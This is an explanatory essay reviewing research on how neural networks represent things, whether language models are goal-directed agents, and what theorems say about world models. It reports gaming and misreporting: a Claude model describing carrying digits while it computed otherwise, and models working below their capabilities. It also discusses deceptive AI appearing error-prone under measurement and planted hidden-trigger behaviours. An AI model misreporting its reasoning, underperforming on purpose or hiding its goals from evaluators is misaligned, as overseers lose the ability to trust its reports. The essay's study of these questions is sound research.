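On a face with 113 hours, the correct answer would score less than 0.002 higher than its neighbours. The network widens this margin by running several clocks at different speeds and adding their scores. On a second clock that turns 150° per hour, the correct answer, 2, again scores 1, but its neighbours score −0.87. Adding the scores from both clocks gives the correct answer a total of 2, its neighbours 0 and any other hour at most 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five speeds, and its answers stayed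 correct when they removed everything except those five components from its output.

Networks don't always learn this method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that modest changes to the architecture led to a different method, which starts from the midpoint between the two positions on the circle. Circles also appear in models trained on ordinary text. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that three mid-sized language models placed numbers on a helix and added them in much the same way as the clock network.

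A model can describe doing arithmetic the way people do when it actually uses a different method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of Anthropic's Claude models correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. When asked how, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do. Inside the network, however, one pathway had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit.

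### What single neurons respond to

If sums look this odd inside a network, everything else might too, and for years the evidence seemed to support this. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that produces a single number, its activation. Many neurons responded to things with no apparent connection. The most famous one, in an image model called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* recounts that in 2023 a project led by Nick Cammarata at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network without enough neurons for every concept uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

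Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew much of this in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now thinks most of the apparent jumble comes from neurons whose responses broaden in small, sensible steps. One neuron in a language model responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The cat-and-car neuron responds to pointed, V-shaped outlines. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, flames of that shape and the faces of foxes also activate it, while rounded shapes suppress it.

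In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. He estimates that about 90% of these units have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, with 2% to 4% still unexplained. The rise from 1.7% to 90% exaggerates the progress because the two figures measure different things, as the commentary *I Can See Everything* points out. On GPT-2 XL itself, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. He concedes that the numbers depend on how weak an activation he includes and on what he counts as a single thing.

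*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, reached a similar result by looking at what neurons do to a model's output. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model fires both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name John, because the software is called John the Ripper.

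The descriptions also have some predictive power. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model short written descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Using these, the judge could distinguish passages in which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. They also report that some neurons do mix meanings.

Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The number of possible combinations is growing as models get larger. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons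 23 open models need for each piece of text to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

A neuron can also be readable without being human-like. People can understand "V-shaped outline" once somebody suggests it, but few would have grouped a cat with a car. Cammarata's experiments are more useful for the question of scaling. He trained versions of InceptionV1, with some modern changes to the architecture, across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable throughout. A small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars. In this case at least, the categories became more specific as the model grew, without becoming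 less human-like.

### Patterns that people miss

An AI can also pick up regularities that people don't know about. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tried to explain why changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice can make an image classifier mistake a dog for a frog. They suspected that the classifier relied on faint patterns that really do distinguish frogs from dogs.

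Let the label y be +1 for a frog and −1 for a dog, and let f(x) be the strength of some feature in picture x. They call the feature useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive even after an opponent makes the most damaging small change to every picture. A non-robust feature is useful, but its average does not stay positive after those changes.

To test the idea, the team slightly altered photographs from ten categories so that an ordinary classifier would mistake one category for another, such as dogs for frogs. They then relabelled the photographs to match these mistakes, so every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 44% of normal photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. If it had learned from the visible shapes, it would have called normal dogs frogs. It must have used the faint patterns,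 which must also occur in unaltered photographs of frogs.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019 that changes to a picture can fool a classifier without containing any useful pattern, so some of these failures are ordinary bugs. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), found that the faint patterns are much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture. These patterns may be shortcuts for one kind of task more than facts that any good model would discover. People are also somewhat sensitive to them. In a 2023 study by Veerabadran and colleagues, participants asked which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance.

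Chess is a cleaner case because a better model of the game wins more games. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned entirely by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for ideas that human players lack. They looked for positions in which AlphaZero rated one line of play above another, then for a direction v in the network's activations that separated the two lines. They required v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ for every pair of matching positions, where z⁺ is the activations in the position from the higher-rated line and z⁻ is those in the position from the lower-rated line. They also wanted v to use as few neurons as possible.

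Most directions found this way would not help a player, so the team kept only those that passed two checks. First, after studying examples of the idea a direction represented, an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero had to get better at choosing the stronger program's moves in new positions. Second, the idea had to be new, meaning that the network's activations from AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than activations from human games did.

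Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles built around the surviving ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried a new set. All four matched AlphaZero's moves more often on the new set. Four players are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and some of the gain could come from getting used to this type of puzzle. But the result fits the view that AlphaZero had learned something true about chess that the best players did not know, and that they could pick up part of it.

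Requiring ideas to be teachable also limits what such a study can find. Chess endgame tables, which programs compute by working backwards from every possible checkmate, contain forced wins more than 500 moves long. Nobody has found a principle behind many of the winning moves, which are correct simply because they lead to a win against every possible reply. An alien model could contain truths of this kind, which people could check without understanding them.

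### Brilliant at proofs, unreliable at counting mugs

Current language models cover the world very unevenly. They have reached gold-medal standard at the world finals in programming and produced computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, yet they still fail at some things children can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for such failures with 544 questions in text and pictures. One shows a row of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another, also shown in Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

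The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers asked each question repeatedly. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if the model got it right consistently across repeated attempts and variants. For the weakest of the 18, the share of families solved at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the share solved every time. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

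These figures are weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday use, because the team chose questions that at least one of five models had already answered incorrectly. *HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids some of this bias by choosing 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, regardless of how models do on them. It still found consistent weaknesses in the models.

The best models solved every family of tasks in *Humanity's First Exam* at least once in four attempts. So they can do tasks such as counting mugs, but less reliably than people. This unreliability would matter most for an agent on long jobs, where one misread label can spoil everything that follows. Gaps like these also close, and Google reports that leading models made significant progress on the exam in six months.

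### Whether models are converging

If larger models all ended up with the same representation of the world, alien encodings would be temporary. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues something close to this, that networks with different designs, trained on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It argues that this happens because few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger networks are better able to find them, and training favours simple solutions.

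"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision and language models using about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, it listed the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. It did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many entries the two lists shared. Better language models agreed more with the vision model. But the highest score was only about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and chance gives about 0.01. The paper leaves open whether this is strong alignment with a lot of noise or weak alignment.

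Some later evidence supports them. Jha, Zhang and colleagues, in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), translated one text model's representations into another's without any matched examples, which would be impossible if the two had no common structure. Other results are less favourable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), showed that several standard measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when there is no real similarity. After they corrected for this, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, though models still matched on which items are neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of pictures and text with millions of items instead of a thousand, and the agreement dropped sharply, partly because the ten nearest neighbours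 are much harder to match among millions of items. The remaining agreement was more on broad categories than on fine detail.

The agreement that remains may exist because the models are converging on reality, or because they are converging on the parts of it that people photograph and write about. Nearly all of the models were trained on data produced by people, so we can't tell from these tests which explanation is right.

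Further training may make models less human-like. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) argue in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* that there is no reason to expect human-like methods to be the best ones for a machine. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained a model to reason by rewarding its final answers, whether or not people could follow each step. Other researchers have dropped words from the reasoning altogether and fed the network's activations straight back into it. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 used ordinary words such as "vantage" and "overshadow" in peculiar, hard-to-interpret ways in its written reasoning.

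Extra training may change the inside of a network less than the model's behaviour suggests. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons before and after extra training that planted particular behaviours, such as a response to a hidden trigger. They concluded that this training reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. But planting one behaviour is a much narrower change than the reinforcement learning that goes into a leading model, so it is unclear whether that longer training also leaves the model with mostly the same set of concepts.

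### A dream about nothing

A coherent model's content is most alien when the model is consistent with itself but represents nothing outside itself. Rao imagines an AI building a fictional world of this kind from internet data, which he regards as a junk heap that gives that world nothing to represent.

Suppose that a network like the one in the taxi experiment learns from millions of rides through an invented city. It might pass every test of coherence against the invented street map, but it would be useless to a driver in Manhattan. If the invented city had Manhattan's exact layout under different street names, though, a list of matching names would make the network an excellent guide, because only the encoding would differ. Whether a coherent model is useful therefore depends on whether its structure matches the world in which it has to act, and on whether its inputs and outputs connect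 the matching parts.

Ordinary training makes it hard for a network to sustain a coherent model of the world that is entirely false. Every prediction that departs from the data adds to the network's error, and the real world shapes the data. Thousands of unconnected texts place Lyon south of Paris because it is south of Paris, so a language model can learn geography from text alone. False beliefs are more likely to survive where nothing in the data contradicts them, as with an event that only one unreliable source describes.

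AlphaZero may be the closest thing to an agent that succeeds with a coherent but alien model of the world. Its model covers a board with 64 squares, and it has no information about anything else. Rao allowed that AlphaGo Zero, a related program that plays Go, might have a very limited worldlike experience. AlphaZero beats everyone at chess because it plays on the same board it learned on. If it had to drive a taxi, its model would be just as coherent but wouldn't help it navigate.

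## What counts as agent-like behaviour, and whether it grows with model size

AlphaZero is therefore an agent only on the chessboard. One way to test whether a system chooses its actions by their consequences is to block the usual route to its goal and see whether it finds another.

### Blocking the route

Rao uses a printed bus timetable to warn against measuring intelligence by how many moves ahead a program looks. The timetable covers perhaps a thousand moves before it repeats, so by that measure it is smarter than anyone who can't memorise it. But it fails the blocked-route test, because if a flood closes the road, it still lists the 8:15 and somebody at the bus company has to work out a diversion.

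A thermostat does slightly better. If someone opens a window, the room cools and the thermostat runs the heating for longer, which is the right response. But it has only one measurement and one action. If someone puts a warm lamp next to the sensor, the thermostat will let the room go cold. If the boiler breaks, it will keep signalling for heat with no effect.

A chess engine can handle far more kinds of obstacles. When an opponent stops one attack, the engine searches for another, and it can do this in almost any legal position. But its only actions are chess moves, so it does nothing to stop someone from switching it off.

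Biological evolution is harder to classify. When an antibiotic blocks a bacterium's growth, resistant strains often appear, so the population gets round the obstacle even though nothing in it predicted what a mutation would do. Evolution tries many variations and keeps the ones that happen to work. It passes the test, but the process takes generations, kills most of the bacteria, and rarely finds a route that starts with a harmful step. Agency is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how many kinds of obstacle a system can get round, how quickly, and with how much loss. A world model helps because the system can reject bad routes without trying them.

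The last case is a text-predicting base model continuing a play in which a courtier plots to poison the king. If the user adds a line in which the king spills the poisoned wine, the model may well have the courtier reach for a dagger, so the courtier tries another method when the first one fails. But if the user follows the scene with the first half of a soup recipe, the model will write the second half, which shows that killing the king was the character's goal and not the model's.

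### A mouse and some cheese

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. We could predict a chess engine's next move by following every step of its program, but it is much easier to assume that it wants to win and ask which move would help. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. It doesn't require the system to have experience, so it suits the version of Rao's argument that leaves experience out.

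*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies the idea with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The method starts with a guess about the system's goal, then models agents that pursue that goal with different amounts of skill and are otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better than chance the best-fitting agent predicts the real system's behaviour.

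Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. An imaginary mouse with skill β moves towards the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

At β = 0 this is one half, and it approaches 1 as β grows. Suppose the real mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best match is β = ln 2, which gives 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability of the mouse's actual move is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a coin toss it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

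| How the mouse behaves | Score |
|---|---|
| Always moves towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Moves towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Always turns right | 0 |
| Always moves away from the cheese | 0.69 |

The mouse that always turns right scores zero because, although it is perfectly predictable, assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help to predict what it does. The mouse that always flees the cheese gets the top score because it is hard to avoid cheese every time by accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can give avoidance a negative score instead.

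The score depends on the conditions of the test. If the cheese were always on the right, a mouse that always turns right would also score 0.69 and would be indistinguishable from a mouse that wants cheese. Moving the cheese distinguishes them, for the same reason that blocking a route does. The score also depends on which goals the researcher considers. If the goal is to do exactly what the system already does, any predictable system could get the maximum score, even a timetable. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards producing its own text wouldn't reveal much.

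They tried the measure in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a square while wind pushes it towards a cliff. The score fell as they made the agent's moves more random. For agents that played perfectly, the score for pursuing the assigned goal also fell as the target area grew, because hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming for it. So the measure shows how much evidence of a goal the behaviour provides, which is limited when the task is easy.

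Some researchers doubt that any such measure can be objective. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the definition used by MacDermott and colleagues and argues that attempts to find goals inside a network also run into problems, such as deciding what counts as a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a capable system with the wrong goal may behave helpfully because helpfulness serves that goal. This makes it hard to tell what an AI is ultimately after, but it matters less for the question of scaling, since a system that gets round every obstacle is a capable agent even if observers disagree about its final goal.

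### Do language models try their best?

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

(R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's measuring skills would allow 17 cm and its actual towers average 16 cm, the score is 0.5. A clumsy model can still score 1 by doing as well as its clumsiness allows.

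The experiments took place in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. Every measurement of a block was off by a random amount, typically about 10%, and the models knew they could measure again to get a better estimate. To find R*, the team tested each part of the job separately, such as estimating one block's height, then simulated how well a model with those skills would do the whole job.

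Most of the eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic performed below their capabilities. All of them took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but continued without doing so. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but did no better than the other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. Telling one model to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below its capabilities.

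Two of the tasks are close to the blocked-route test. In one, the simulator replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted the model with a Wikipedia excerpt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still used nearly all of their ability. In the other, a tower of blocks collapsed partway through, and the model could either rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, models that scored higher on the main tasks also tended to rebuild more. Everitt and colleagues suggest that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model, because the models' ranking stayed roughly the same from task to task.

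The ranking did not simply follow skill. Gemini 2.0 Flash, from Google's lighter and cheaper line, scored higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a previous-generation model from the larger line, so something other than size affects how persistently a model works. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the team left out models trained to reason at length because they kept inventing the simulator's replies. Some of the apparent lack of effort may also come from training that rewards short answers, in which case the models were balancing the block task against another goal.

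### The predictor, its characters and its plans

In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus distinguished between a text predictor and the characters in the text it produces, comparing the predictor to the laws of physics and the characters to the things those laws govern. Physics governs a student sitting an exam, but we don't judge physics by the student's mark. Similarly, the same model can write a saint, a schemer or a fool, each with different goals and levels of skill.

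This explains the courtier and the soup, and also why a predictor doesn't automatically have the goal of minimising its training error. A system with the goal of making accurate predictions might steer a conversation towards something easy to predict, such as the same word over and over. Pretraining gives a model no practice at this because the text is already fixed, so its predictions can't change what comes next.

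A character in a story is a limited sort of agent, however, because the model writes both what the character attempts and what happens as a result. The courtier's dagger may work only because the model wrote a careless guard. A proper test needs something outside the model to determine the result. Software can do this by running the commands that a model writes and adding the real results to its input. If a character gets round obstacles under those conditions, the obstacles are real, and it makes little practical difference whether the agent is the character or the model.

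A plan can be dangerous even if the AI that produced it doesn't want anything. Veedrac's essay *Optimality Is the Tiger, and Agents Are Its Teeth* (2022) describes a very capable language model that has no goals and only answers questions. A user asks it how to get a lot of paperclips. A good answer might be a short program that repeatedly asks the model what to do next and carries out its replies. The model can write this program without wanting paperclips or wanting to be used again. It only has to find answers that would work, and running an agent is an effective way to get many things done.

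The program and the model together can pass the blocked-route test if the program includes each failure in its next question to the model. The model can't pass on its own because it answers once and stops. So even if a language model is not an agent, a few lines of code would turn it into part of one. The resulting agent can only be as good as the model's plans, which depend on its knowledge of the world. Veedrac assumes the model has that knowledge, whereas Rao denies that a model can get it from the internet. Neither essay shows how reliably an actual model keeps to a goal over many steps. That persistence comes more directly from reinforcement learning.

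### A hot mess

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked how consistency changes as models grow and tasks get longer. They wanted to know whether an advanced AI that goes wrong will steadily pursue the wrong goal or act in ways that serve no goal at all.

To measure this, the team gave a model the same task many times and split its error into bias and variance. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance is how much its answers differ from one another. For numerical answers,

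error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its average output is correct, so the error is all variance. A model that alternates between 11 and 15 has an average output of 13, so its squared bias is 9, its variance is 4 and its total error is 13. Variance therefore accounts for 4/13 of the error, or about 31%. Hägele and colleagues call this share error-incoherence. It describes only the model's mistakes, not the coherence of its world model.

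The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI would behave if, for example, somebody wanted to switch it off. For multiple-choice questions, the team used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. For software, they looked at which automated tests the repaired code passed on each attempt. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

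The clearest result is that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions usually take longer, which could explain this, so the team also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still much less consistent, although their accuracy was similar. This doesn't prove that length causes inconsistency, because an attempt may run long when the model has already become confused. Allowing more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

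The results for size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. Variance made up a smaller share of their error on easy questions, but on the hardest questions that share stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the transformers grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this as evidence that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps.

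They conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a bad goal. They also argue on theoretical grounds that only a tiny fraction of all systems that move from state to state steadily optimise one fixed goal, so a developer shouldn't expect to get such a system without a great deal of effort.

### The quarrel over "incoherence"

The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that coherence stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments. The exceptions included the transformers that imitated an optimiser and the hardest of five groups of questions for Google's Gemma 3 models. The larger Gemma models were more coherent on the other four groups. Some of the other apparent increases in incoherence looked like noise to the post's author. After a reader, David Johnston, pointed out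 mixed results among the leading models, the author softened a claim that coherence had risen in almost every experiment.

The more important objection is to defining incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 counts as extremely incoherent, even though it hardly ever goes far wrong. A rock, which does the same thing whatever happens, counts as perfectly coherent. Error-incoherence can also rise while variance falls. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.5, 40% of it from variance, and a larger model has an error of 0.2, 60% of it from variance. The larger model has a higher error-incoherence, but its variance is lower (0.12 compared with 0.2) and it makes fewer mistakes. For an agent that has to reach its goals reliably, the total error matters more than the share that comes from variance.

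The author also rejects the argument that agent-like systems are too rare among all possible systems for training to find them. Systems that produce grammatical English are extremely rare too, and training finds them anyway. Developers are now trying hard to train models that complete long and difficult tasks. The tasks agents can finish have grown longer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models become less able to stick to a goal as they become more capable.

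A reply from the study's side accepted some of the criticism, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that parts of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligent AI. It suggested that the consistency of errors across repeated attempts would be a more precise name for what the study had measured.

Johnston gave the best defence of the study, arguing that a very capable AI with the wrong goal should fail consistently, because random changes of direction would waste its ability. For example, one AI failed consistently in a video game because it had learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. High variance is therefore some evidence that a model is making mistakes rather than skilfully pursuing another goal. The post's author replied that a deceptive AI could behave well and look only error-prone while people were measuring it. Both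 points seem right, so the experiments are weak evidence about what goals a far more capable system would have.

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of coherence. Another reader observed that Google is probably less coherent than it was with ten employees, because its parts work together less well than they could, yet it can pursue far larger projects. The reader suggested the term "relative coherence" for how well the parts work together compared with how well they could, and "absolute coherence" for the ability to put many things together. Superhuman agency requires mainly absolute coherence, so a system could waste much of its ability through poor internal coordination and still reach its goals more often than people do.

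### Do larger models want things more consistently?

If larger models were becoming agents with goals of their own, their preferences might become more orderly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question with the options in both orders because models often favour the first option.

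They then tried to explain all of a model's choices with a single ranking. Each outcome gets an average value μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If x is worth 1, y is worth 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If one set of values predicts new choices well, the preferences are orderly.

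The more capable models had firmer preferences, and a single ranking predicted those preferences better. They also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three options produced a circle, compared with a quarter if choices were random. Capable models were also better at valuing a gamble by its possible results, and an intermediate step by where it was likely to lead. The pattern for intermediate steps disappeared when the team made the links between steps and results unrealistic, so at least some of the models' preferences depended on their knowledge of what causes what.

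In a further test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge with scale and that models increasingly act on them. But their charts mostly compare models by score on a general-knowledge test. Higher-scoring models differ from the others in data and training as well as size, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of scaling.

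Ranking outcomes is also different from working towards them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the ranking exercise with seven newer models. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its piece won, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either high or low in that model's ranking. Three other language models judged the pieces without seeing this promise.

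The pieces written for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since pieces written after an explicit appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time. The promises did have some effect, because pieces written for a plainly harmful outcome won only 40.5% of the time against pieces with no promise attached. Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers probably train models to avoid, so this result may reflect that training more than the models' wider ranking of outcomes. A model might also put little effort into earning a promised outcome that it has no reason to believe will happen.

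The rankings may not be a fixed property of a model either. Mazeika and colleagues found them stable when they translated the questions into seven languages or changed the wording, but *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that deployment context reshapes a model's preferences. The distinction between a predictor and its characters would lead us to expect this. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers preferences from the actions models choose when the results are uncertain. These inferred preferences predicted the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. Models' actions may therefore reveal steadier aims than their stated rankings do.

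Weaker models had much less orderly preferences, so orderly preferences may be a counterexample to Rao's fourth premise, that scaling can't supply what a system lacks. But the ability to keep going after the tower falls is closer to what an agent needs. The evidence suggests that this ability depends on training at least as much as on size.

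## Whether an agent can succeed with a wrong model: the theorems

An agent that rebuilds a fallen tower will keep failing if it is wrong about why towers fall. How wrong can it be and still succeed? Rao's first premise is that a powerful agent needs a coherent model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued nearly the opposite, that the world is its own best model and a machine could behave intelligently by sensing and reacting, without storing a description of its surroundings. Many later systems seem to support Brooks, because they learn a policy directly from rewards and have no separate part that predicts anything.

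### What a competent agent has to know

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that an agent can't avoid learning a world model if it can reach a wide enough range of goals. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The chance that an action leads to a particular next state depends only on the current state and the action, and it never changes.
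- The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and doesn't choose at random.

A list that gives the probability of each next state, for every state and action, is a complete world model because anyone who has it can simulate the world.

A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences, such as either repairing a machine or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal with up to n sub-goals in a row, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.2, if the best possible agent would achieve a goal 90% of the time, the agent has to achieve it at least 72% of the time.

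The theorem is that the agent's choices then determine an estimate of every P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the world's probabilities, its policy must contain that information, even if no part of the agent looks like a model. This is true regardless of how the agent works inside or how it learned.

People often cite an older theorem for this conclusion, from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." According to Richens and colleagues, the paper showed only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator follows a fixed rule. That rule could be to do the same thing in every state, which requires no knowledge of the system.

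### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose a robot has a key that opens a stiff lock with probability 0.3 on each attempt. To find out what the robot's behaviour implies about this number, we give it an either-or goal. It succeeds if it presses a red button and the lock then opens at most k times in ten attempts, or if it presses a blue button and the lock then opens more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the lock opens, so its best strategy is to press the button for the more likely outcome, then keep returning to the lock until it has made ten attempts.

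For k = 2, the chance of at most two openings is 38% and the chance of more than two is 62%, so a perfect robot presses blue. For k = 3, the chance of at most three openings is 65%, so it presses red. The switch from blue to red at k = 3 gives an estimate of about 3/10.

A robot with a failure rate of 0.2 may press the worse button, but only if that button's chance of success is at least 80% of the better one's. Here the ratio is 62% at k = 2 and 54% at k = 3, so even this robot has to switch at the same point. For other probabilities and numbers of attempts, the two chances can be close around the switch. The robot may then switch a little early or late, which is why the error in the bound grows with δ.

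The button counts as one sub-goal, and each attempt counts as two, one for using the key at the lock and one for the required result. A goal with N attempts has 2N + 1 sub-goals. In terms of attempts, the bound is √(P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ))). For a robot that never fails avoidably (δ = 0), this is the standard error of estimating P by trying the lock N times and counting how often it opens.

When n = 51, which allows 25 attempts, and δ = 0.2, the error for an event with P = 0.5 is at most √(0.5 / (50 × 0.8)) = √0.0125, or about 0.11. For P = 0.01, it is at most √(0.0198 / 40), or about 0.022. The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

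| Sub-goals in a row (n) | Failure rate (δ) | Largest error when P = 0.5 | Largest error when P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.022 |
| 401 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.022 |
| 5,001 | 0.2 | 0.011 | 0.0022 |

The theorem puts the same limit on the largest error in an agent's model whether the agent achieves 10% of the possible success rate on goals with 401 sub-goals or 80% on goals with 51. So an agent needs a good model to succeed at long tasks even occasionally. But goals must be about a hundred times as long to reduce the error limit to a tenth.

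The error of 0.022 in the last column is small in absolute terms but more than twice the probability itself, so a competent agent might treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible, or as three times as likely as it is. An event with a 1% chance doesn't happen at all in 78% of runs of 25 attempts, so the agent can usually succeed without knowing about it. The theorem counts only successes and failures, so it doesn't require the agent to know more about rare events that would do enormous damage than about other rare events.

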